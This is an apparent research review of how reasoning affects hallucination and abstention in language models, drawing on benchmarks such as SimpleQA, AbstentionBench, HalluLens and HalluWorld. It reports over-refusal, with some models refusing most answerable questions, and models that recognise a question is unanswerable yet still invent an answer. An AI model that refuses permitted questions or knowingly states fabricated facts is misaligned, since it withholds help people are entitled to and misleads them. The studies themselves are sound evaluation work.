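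The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 need caution. Both models abstained on more than 80% of questions when the prompt invited them to, so Zhao and colleagues left the invitation out for both. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4's prompt also told the model to use its whole reasoning budget, which would make no sense with reasoning off. Sonnet 4's two results therefore come from different prompts as well as different reasoning settings.

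All six models also reasoned at a low setting, with traces averaging about 190 to 620 tokens on SimpleQA. These results compare no reasoning with a small amount of it, and much longer reasoning had a different effect.

### Longer traces and the willingness to answer

In the main experiment, the team varied how long 14 reasoning models reasoned, using an effort setting for some and a limit on reasoning tokens for others. For the open-weight Qwen3 and distilled R1 models, the team added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue. A third test, FACTS Parametric, supplied 600 questions that resemble ordinary web searches.

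Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but got almost the same number of questions right. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At high effort, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, almost the same share as with no reasoning, although it also got about twice as many questions right as with no reasoning.

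Two models went the other way. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues took the questions where a model hallucinated at one reasoning level but not the other, and checked whether the reply without a hallucination was a correct answer or an abstention. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the hallucinations that disappeared in Grok-3 mini became abstentions, as did 88.8% of those in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. If longer reasoning had helped the models remember, many of these hallucinations should have become correct answers.

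Conversely, the increases came mostly from a model answering questions it had previously declined. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95.0% of its new hallucinations on SimpleQA were on such questions, and at most 5% replaced a correct answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES is an exception. When its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared became correct answers. One question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the limit cut off the model's reasoning after it had worked out only that she would have been born in 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

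An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how reasoning can lead a model to answer instead of abstaining. The model was asked in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. At low effort, it considers 2011, 2012 and 2014, notes that it is uncertain and abstains. At high effort, it suggests 2005, speculates that his CV lists the award under that year, and then writes that it recalls seeing his name on the association's 2005 list. It answers 2005, but the reference answer is 1993.

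Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. This is weak evidence that the model settles on an answer sooner at high effort, because those traces were more than eight times as long and the wrong answers probably appeared after more text.

Extra computation doesn't always make models abstain less. In another experiment, the team sampled up to 15 separate replies to each question and took the most common one. This reduced wrong answers for all five models tested, including GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, which had given more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Abstention again explained most of the change. If a model often replies "I don't know" and otherwise guesses a different year each time, its most common reply will be "I don't know".

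### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

An overall accuracy figure can hide many changes in both directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted these changes for five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, before developing a training method to reduce the harmful ones. For Qwen3-8B, the questions divide into four groups:

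| | Right with reasoning on | Wrong with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Right with reasoning off | 44.68% | 7.50% |
| Wrong with reasoning off | 11.74% | 36.08% |

The first row sums to 52.18%, the model's accuracy without reasoning, and the first column sums to 56.42%, its accuracy with reasoning. Reasoning corrected the answers to 11.74% of questions and made the answers to 7.50% wrong, for a net gain of 4.24 points. It therefore corrected about a quarter of the model's wrong answers (11.74 out of 47.82) and made about one in seven of its right answers wrong (7.50 out of 52.18).

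In one case, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, Qwen3 correctly answered Australia without a reasoning trace, but with one it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues found that reasoning raised TriviaQA accuracy from 61.1% to 65.1%. Wang and colleagues got nearly identical totals, and also counted the answers that changed. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 10.2% of questions and made right answers wrong on 6.3%, for a net gain of about four points.

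The balance depends on the task. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on TriviaQA, two more tests of factual recall (NQ_Open and PopQA) and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| NQ_Open | 9.4% | 8.1% | 21% |
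| PopQA | 7.1% | 4.6% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 6.0% | 0.9% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues call the right-to-wrong changes "thinking-induced hallucination", but some of them may not be hallucinations. Their scoring treats an abstention as wrong, so a correct answer that becomes "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Such cases could account for some of the changes, since Qwen3-8B abstained far more often with reasoning on in the SimpleQA experiment, where the prompt invited it to abstain.

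The other problem is that some answers would change even if reasoning stayed off. The models generated text partly at random, so they could get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose Qwen3-8B had an even chance of being right on 30% of the questions and was consistently right or consistently wrong on each of the others. If it answered every question twice with reasoning off, a quarter of that 30%, or 7.5% of all questions, would go from right to wrong on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the same figure to reasoning. Running each mode twice would have given them a baseline to subtract.

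Their training data offer better evidence that reasoning matters for particular questions. The team sampled six replies with reasoning and six without to each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-4B, they kept 5,660 questions, or about 7%. These were questions that the model got right all six times with reasoning and never without it, and questions on which it did much better without reasoning. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance on any one question, so reasoning does seem to affect whether the model gets some questions right. But the total includes both questions where reasoning helped and questions where it hurt, so it doesn't show how many answers reasoning made worse.

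### Summaries at different reasoning settings

A reasoning trace may help a model retrieve a fact when it answers a closed-book question, but in summarisation the document already supplies the facts. Vectara found that telling V3 to think step by step reduced its hallucination rate, but a later study of GPT-5 suggests that more reasoning can increase hallucination.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, assembled 100 documents from each of eight datasets: news articles, groups of related news articles, chat dialogues, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, novels and tables from papers. To test reasoning effort, they raised GPT-5's setting in steps from minimal to high on the how-to guides, scientific papers and tables.

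Yuan and Zhang measured how faithful the summaries were to their sources with two automatic graders. SummaC uses a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and AlignScore uses a model trained to rate how well one text supports another. As GPT-5's reasoning effort increased, its AlignScore fell steeply and its SummaC score fell more gently. Two measures of similarity to human-written summaries stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang concluded that GPT-5 can "over-think" a document and fill gaps in the source.

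They then varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with less consistent results. Higher scores mean more faithful summaries:

| Reasoning budget | News: SummaC | News: AlignScore | Papers: SummaC | Papers: AlignScore | Tables: SummaC | Tables: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.322 | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.878 | 0.307 | 0.989 |
| 256 tokens | 0.328 | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.976 | 0.294 | 0.994 |
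| 1,024 tokens | 0.318 | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.747 | 0.296 | 0.987 |

AlignScore was best at the middle reasoning budget for all three kinds of document. On scientific papers, the largest budget gave the worst AlignScore but the best SummaC score, so whether the longest reasoning helped or hurt depends on the grader.

Other results from the same study suggest that AlignScore is too erratic to settle the question. In one method, GPT-4.1 wrote several summaries with the standard prompt and selected the best. On news articles, the selected summaries had an AlignScore of 6.4 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for single summaries from the same prompt. Their SummaC scores were much closer, at 40.4 and 45.5, and a language-model grader rated both almost perfect. Choosing among ordinary summaries is unlikely to have reduced faithfulness as much as AlignScore indicates.

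Some scores also seem to have been copied by mistake. A step-by-step prompt has identical scores on all eight datasets with two worked examples and with none, although both graders' scores for other methods changed.

Human ratings would be more convincing, and Yuan and Zhang collected some. Two doctoral students rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 and gave GPT-5 an average of 4.42, against 4.22 for GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt. But these are different models, and the students rated GPT-5 at only one effort setting, so the ratings can't confirm that its summaries got worse with more reasoning. The GPT-5 result is a reason to test the effect with human raters, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether it occurs in other models.

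### Artificial worlds with known answers

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) makes grading mistakes matter less by setting each question in a small world where the researchers control every fact. They choose which part of the world the model sees and which source it should trust when two conflict. Any claim that is false in that world counts as a hallucination, and a program with access to the world's full state can check it.

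The test has three kinds of world:

- Grid worlds are rooms on a square grid with keys, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. Some have notice boards that lie, and the model should trust what it has observed instead. There are 839 questions across 33 levels.
- Chess positions come from real puzzles, with 14 random legal moves added so that the model can't rely on remembering them.
- Terminal records are long logs of an AI agent attempting software tasks, with 529 questions about what happened.

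The questions also fall into types. Perception questions ask about something in view, such as how many blue balls there are. Memory questions require the model to keep track of earlier observations. Causal questions ask what an action would lead to, such as which tiles will still be dry after several more steps of a flood. Some questions test whether the model recognises that it lacks evidence, and others combine several skills.

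The table compares error rates with reasoning off and at medium effort:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perception | 3.7% → 1.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% | 0.3% → 0.4% |
| Grid, memory | 3.8% → 3.8% | 5.0% → 6.2% | 5.2% → 5.9% |
| Grid, causal | 20.1% → 25.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 24.5% → 25.3% |
| Grid, all questions | 5.9% → 6.4% | 7.2% → 7.7% | 4.8% → 5.0% |
| Chess, causal | 50.0% → 48.0% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% |
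| Chess, all questions | 33.3% → 24.7% | 39.7% → 19.8% | 48.3% → 0.3% |
| Terminal, all questions | not reported | 20.8% → 17.8% | 13.6% → 5.9% |

In the grid worlds, reasoning halved Opus 4.6's error rate on perception questions but raised its error rate on causal questions by five percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Its causal error rate was higher at all four reasoning settings than with reasoning off, reaching 27.1% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's error rates barely changed at any setting.

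Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with perception questions because they require careful reading, but can add errors on causal questions because the model has to simulate what happens next and may invent something at each extra step. The chess results don't fully fit this explanation. Working out the position after a hypothetical move is also a simulation, but reasoning didn't increase errors there for any of the three models, and it almost eliminated GPT-5.5's.

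One difference is that the rules of chess appear many times in models' training data, while the grid worlds have unfamiliar rules. In one level, a gate stays open permanently once triggered, and in another with the same layout, it locks again. A model that starts from the wrong rule will be wrong however carefully it reasons.

False information on notice boards probably isn't the main cause of the five-point increase. Liu and colleagues class six of the nine causal levels among the hardest, including both levels where the notice board is wrong. On those six, Opus 4.6's average error rate was about 31% without reasoning and 29% with it, and the rate didn't rise by much more than four points on any of them. Most of the increase must therefore come from the three easier levels, which involve putting out a fire, escaping a flood and choosing between three routes. Reasoning seems to have hurt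 Opus mainly on problems it could often solve without reasoning.

The gains may come partly from the larger token limit with reasoning on. Liu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for reasoning. Some chess questions ask how many pieces a player lost over up to 88 moves, and a model limited to 256 tokens can't write out much of that count. A fairer comparison would let the model show its working in the answer when reasoning is off.

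HalluWorld counts any false claim about the world, so its scores combine invented facts with calculation errors, such as a miscounted capture in chess, that most people wouldn't call hallucinations. Reasoning would help with many of the calculation errors, so the large improvements in chess don't imply that a model will invent fewer facts about history.

### Which tasks benefit from reasoning

What matters most is whether the model has access to the information it needs. Zhao and colleagues make this precise with a result from information theory. Let A be the correct answer and R the model's reply, and let I measure how much one thing reveals about another. If the model can't search or use other outside sources, then

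I(A; R) ≤ I(A; model)

Reasoning can use what the weights contain but can't add to it. For a question with m equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

1 − (I(A; model) + log 2) / log m

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training data. The model has no information about the date, and there are 365 possibilities, so the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. The true rate for a blind guess is over 99%. The formula limits accuracy but doesn't predict hallucination, because it counts abstentions as failures, and a model that recognised its ignorance could abstain without stating anything false.

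The team tested the idea on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for obscure facts that normally require a search. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not raise accuracy, and the model gave wrong answers to over 10% more of the questions.

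Even in a closed-book test, a model may have the information but fail to use it when it answers immediately. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with a short reasoning trace, which means many of the answers must already have been in its weights. Qwen3-8B did not improve on SimpleQA, presumably because it had never learned those facts, but it doubled its score on FRAMES, where the individual facts are often better known and the hard part is combining them.

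Reasoning is also less likely to introduce hallucinations when the model can check each step against something. In GSM8K the problem states the numbers, and in chess the board and the rules determine the position after each move. A model reasoning about when someone received an award has nothing similar to check against, so it can mistake a guess for a fact it remembers. Summarization is less clear, because the model can check against the document, but a good summary may need few intermediate steps, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to add claims that aren't in the document.

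Whether reasoning raises or lowers the hallucination rate depends partly on how often the model abstains without it. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 58% of SimpleQA questions, so many abstentions could become wrong answers when reasoning was turned on. GPT-5 mini declined only 3%, so its wrong answers could hardly increase. The prompt can also change how often a model abstains. When Zhao and colleagues stopped inviting models to say "I don't know", Qwen3-8B with reasoning on gave wrong answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions, three times as many as with the invitation.

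## Tests with questions that have no answer

How many wrong answers a model gives on SimpleQA depends on what it knows and on how readily it answers when it doesn't know. Researchers can largely separate the two by asking questions that have no answer. Any definite reply is then wrong, however many facts the model can recall, so the share of such replies mostly reflects its willingness to answer. Test designers use several types of question:

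- Missing information: how much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram, if the owner doesn't give its weight?
- False premise: in what year did the second tower at Carrow Point collapse, when the lighthouse has only ever had one?
- Invented entity: what is Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong that doesn't exist, known for?
- Unknowable fact: where are all the aliens?

Knowledge still helps with some of these questions, since a model that knows Carrow Point has one tower can more easily reject the false premise. Questions with missing information are the cleanest test, because a model can usually find the gap by reading the prompt carefully.

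### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Besides the types above, it covers matters of opinion, ambiguous requests and events too recent for the model to know about. It also includes answerable questions, which show whether a model abstains when it shouldn't.

For mathematics and science, the team took problems that give facts before the question and deleted those facts. For example, "A keeper climbs 120 steps four times a day. How many steps is that in a week?" would lose its first sentence.

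A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads each question and final answer and decides whether the tested model abstained. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification or answering only part of the question. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. The grader was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, but the sample's answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the grader's accuracy may differ on reasoning models' answers.

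Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated 20 models. To study the effect of reasoning training, they compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. On average, abstention was 24% lower in the reasoning models. It was also lower on mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasised, even though they answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

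Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked reasoning examples, so these pairs provide little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. To study those effects, the team tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Recall rose in most categories during supervised and preference tuning, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But on questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply in the supervised stage, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Supervised tuning can therefore also make a model less likely to abstain.

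The team also varied how long s1.1 could reason, cutting off its trace at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention didn't improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while changing o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and non-reasoning models without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. However, the prompt contains no information about any particular question. If it helps, the model must already be able to recognise some unanswerable questions and be answering them anyway. The reasoning traces also suggest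 this, since they contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did.

### Training with and without unanswerable problems

R1-Distill-Llama-70B might abstain less than Llama 3.3 because it learned to reason, or because DeepSeek's training examples contained few refusals. Researchers who run the training themselves can separate such causes by training two copies of the same model and changing only one thing between the training runs.

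Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on unanswerable questions. They started from about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable. It could delete or blur a key fact, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself.

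In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The rewritten version doesn't say where the numbers start, so other answers also fit. A model trained only on ordinary problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits the average, but the problem doesn't give that count, so the model made it up.

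Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of those rewritten by o3-mini to be valid. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a competition problem is solvable. For testing, the team used 246 rewritten problems that people had verified.

Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A refusal earned no reward on an ordinary problem, as in DeepSeek's training on mathematics, but "I don't know" was the only reply rewarded on an unanswerable one. Standard training had no unanswerable problems, so it never rewarded refusing.

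After standard training, the models almost never refused. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The training made an existing weakness worse, since the model had already failed to refuse 70% of these problems before it began. The next table compares standard training with a second run in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data:

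| Standard → with 10% unanswerable | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refused, rewritten competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Refused, SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Correct, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
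| Correct, AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

Both runs used reinforcement learning to train the four models to reason, yet three of the models refused most unanswerable questions after one run and almost none after the other. The drop in refusals therefore depends heavily on whether the training ever rewards a refusal, and is not an inevitable result of learning to reason. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems in its training data, and it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when such problems made up 30% of the data.

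Alongside this improvement, accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 3 to 10 points, though that test has only 40 problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The scoring also affects these refusal rates. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. A model that wrote "the answer cannot be determined" would have failed, although AbstentionBench would have counted the same reply as an abstention.

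### Invented entities and over-refusal

Shi and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, even though the training contained only mathematics. But they didn't give the models any answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would have scored 100% on SelfAware, despite being useless for factual questions.

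In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked language models about things that do not exist. They made 8,000 names of non-existent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names, then checked them against databases of real ones. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to confirm that none existed. Their false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. In one example, a Claude model described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico.

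The 13 models accepted the mixed names far more often than the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the others. A scrambled Latin name may be harder to reject because it looks like the name of a real but obscure species.

Bang and colleagues also asked 5,000 answerable questions based on Wikipedia articles. Here are the results for five of the models, with the acceptance rate averaged over the two groups of invented names:

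| Model | Accepted invented names | Refused answerable questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 83% | 1% | 24% |

Much of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer. It looks three times as reliable as GPT-4o on the invented names alone, but it also refused 83% of the questions that had answers. Google's Gemma models similarly refused to discuss medicines, whether they existed or not. Llama-3.1-405B accepted fewer invented names than the 8B model and refused fewer questions that had answers, so it was better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

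HalluLens included no reasoning models, unlike PhantomBench, where they often did worse on invented concepts than smaller general-purpose models.

### Does the early finding still hold in 2026?

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one number missing, and warned every model in the prompt that information might be missing. All the reasoning models still did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models as a group did better at abstaining.

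Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning training. But they measured the gap between answering and abstaining, which also widens when a model gets better at answering. The two versions of each model may also differ in ways other than reasoning training.

They also tested people and analysed answers from 83 participants. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than these participants did. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models wrote free-form answers.

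Several studies found that models often detect that a question can't be answered and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't act on the distinction. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that the open and closed models they tested abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on such questions with reinforcement learning, and its abstention rate rose from 21% to 64%. In 78% of cases, the trained model detected in its reasoning trace that information was missing, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and still answered.

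To close this gap, Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. The models then abstained nearly every time they detected missing information.

A much smaller intervention also helps. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave three Qwen3 reasoning models a two-sentence prompt telling them to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. They also trained each model on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate missing. The training made the model behave without the prompt as it would have with it, and didn't use a reference answer.

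| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions: original model | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| With the prompt | 70% | 75% | 79% |
| After training on one problem | 64% | 86% | 86% |
| Refused answerable questions: original model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the prompt | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| After training on one problem | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The models refused very few answerable questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored, abstention didn't improve, which suggests that the missing information mattered. However, the original models may not have invented an answer every time they failed. Li and Gu also counted it as a failure when a model never finished reasoning, so some of the gains could come from models finishing more often.

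Evidence on larger commercial models is more limited. The model-ranking company Arena describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. In most model families outside Anthropic's, turning on extended reasoning made models worse at spotting nonsense. But Arena describes no sensible questions for comparison, so a model that objected to every question would rank first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which may have helped its score.

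The early finding therefore still holds for many open reasoning models and for several commercial families up to early 2026. The Anthropic results suggest it isn't universal, and the training experiments show that developers can largely reverse it. None of these studies covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The Gemini 4 models abstain readily on AA-Omniscience, but its creators tell models in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong.

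### Missing premises and obscure facts

A model that abstains on unanswerable mathematics may still guess at obscure facts, because detecting that a question is incomplete is different from detecting that its own memory is unreliable. Results for Qwen3-8B suggest that these abilities can differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues tested it with reasoning on and a prompt that did not invite it to abstain, and it declined fewer than 10% of SimpleQA questions. Li and Gu also did not invite the original Qwen3-8B to abstain, but it abstained on 48% of unanswerable questions.

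AbstentionBench also shows that the relationship between accuracy and abstention varies with the type of question. Models that answered more school mathematics problems correctly tended to abstain more on the unanswerable versions. On questions about recent events, the more accurate models tended to abstain less when their information was out of date.

Questions about invented entities resemble questions about obscure facts more closely, because the model has to recognise that it has no memory of the subject. But it may remember fragments about a real obscure person or species, which could make it more likely to guess than if it remembered nothing.

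## Checks of the reasoning text itself

Most hallucination tests grade only the final answer, so when the answer is right, they miss an invented fact in the reasoning trace, such as Ada Finch's apprenticeship. Whether such a fact should count depends on who relies on the trace and whether these errors affect answers.

### Does a false step matter if the answer is right?

False steps are worth counting partly because people read traces. A chemist might trust a proposed molecule because the trace describes features that would make it suitable, even if the molecule lacks them. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that the written explanation may be the main thing a chemist can review. They did not test whether false explanations lead chemists to worse decisions.

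False steps may also lead to wrong answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 2,000 short factual questions 100 times each, then used the same model with web search to check every fact in the traces. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

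Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Yu and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. Traces with false facts still did worse, but the difference seems much smaller. In a simulation, keeping only traces whose facts were all true raised accuracy by 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points over keeping any trace that stated facts. This selection can't help on questions where every trace contains a false fact, but the small gains suggest that question difficulty explains much of the original gap. The team also notes that it didn't insert the false facts experimentally, so the comparison can't show that those facts caused the wrong answers.

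Models sometimes state false facts even when they have learned the correct ones. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that in nearly 70% of the cases where a reasoning step contained a hallucination, the model gave the correct fact when asked without the preceding steps. Something in those steps had apparently caused the error.

The argument against counting false steps is that a trace is a draft, in which a model may try a guess and drop it. Yu and colleagues note that even a long failed line of reasoning can be harmless if the model discards it. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) calls hallucination "ultimately an *answer-level* property" and notes that a model can vary its intermediate steps without changing its answer.

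Automatic graders may not account for guesses that a model makes and later rejects while reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, a grader language model labels each sentence of a trace as hallucinated, not hallucinated or containing no factual information, with no separate label for rejected guesses. The grader also works without web search on TriviaQA, because searching for every sentence of a long trace is expensive.

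A compromise would be to count only the errors that later steps rely on, which people can identify fairly consistently. When two members of Yu's laboratory independently labelled 48 traces, they agreed more closely on whether a later step reused an error (Cohen's kappa of 0.86) than on whether a premise was unsupported (0.65).

### Traces and answers based on a supplied text

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text. They used five datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and examined the reasoning traces on NewsQA. Qwen3-32B judged whether the news article supported each answer and each sentence of the trace.

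Some sentences have little to do with the answer, so the team also identified the key ones. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one the answer depended on most, then worked backwards from it in the same way.

| NewsQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers supported by the article | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Traces with every sentence supported | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Traces with every key sentence supported | 39.1% | 52.9% |
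| Unsupported sentences in traces with right answers | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| Unsupported sentences in traces with wrong answers | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more common in traces than in answers. The first two rows exaggerate the difference because one unsupported sentence fails a whole trace, so longer traces are more likely to fail. Vectara's test penalises long summaries in the same way.

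The last two rows give a fairer comparison. Overall, between 21% and 41% of the sentences in R1-Distill's traces were unsupported, compared with 33% of its answers, so its traces were not clearly worse than its answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, between 8% and 20% of trace sentences were unsupported, compared with 8% of answers. The grader also saw each sentence without the rest of the trace, so it may have marked some tentative guesses as unsupported.

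Even so, about one sentence in five was unsupported when R1-Distill answered correctly. To find out whether these errors could do harm, the team had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The models gave unsupported answers to 59% (R1-Distill) and 49% (Qwen3-1.7B) of these questions. But the team told GPT-5.2 to write misleading questions, and from every five kept the one that caused the most errors. The experiment shows that the same misunderstanding can produce a wrong answer, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

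The team then trained R1-Distill with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. During training, the model gave more answers that the article supported, but more of its traces contained at least one unsupported sentence. An alternative method, FaithRL, used Vectara's HHEM classifier to reward supported sentences and penalise unsupported ones when the answer was right. It reduced the share of unsupported sentences in traces with right answers from 21.0% to 7.5% for R1-Distill and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B graded these results, so the improvement doesn't depend on the classifier used for the reward.

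Trace length may explain part of the harm from answer-only training. Qwen3-1.7B generated about eight times as many tokens with answer-only training as with FaithRL. If R1-Distill's traces also grew longer, more of them would contain at least one unsupported sentence even if the share of unsupported sentences stayed the same.

### Fabricated claims in chemistry

Chemistry allows a more objective check, because a program can compare a claim about a molecule with the molecule's structure. In July 2026, Li and colleagues used this kind of check to test four open reasoning models on 12 chemistry tasks. They focused on functional groups, small arrangements of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that give molecules characteristic properties.

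Their program searches a trace for the names of functional groups and looks for each group in the molecule the question is about, the model's answer and, if there is one, the reference answer. For some tasks, it also accepts groups named in the question. It counts a claim as fabricated only if the group appears in none of these. In one case, the model Chem-R described nitrogen atoms in its trace but then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen. An author checked 257 of the claims and found that the program had extracted 97% of them correctly. The check did not measure how many claims the program missed.

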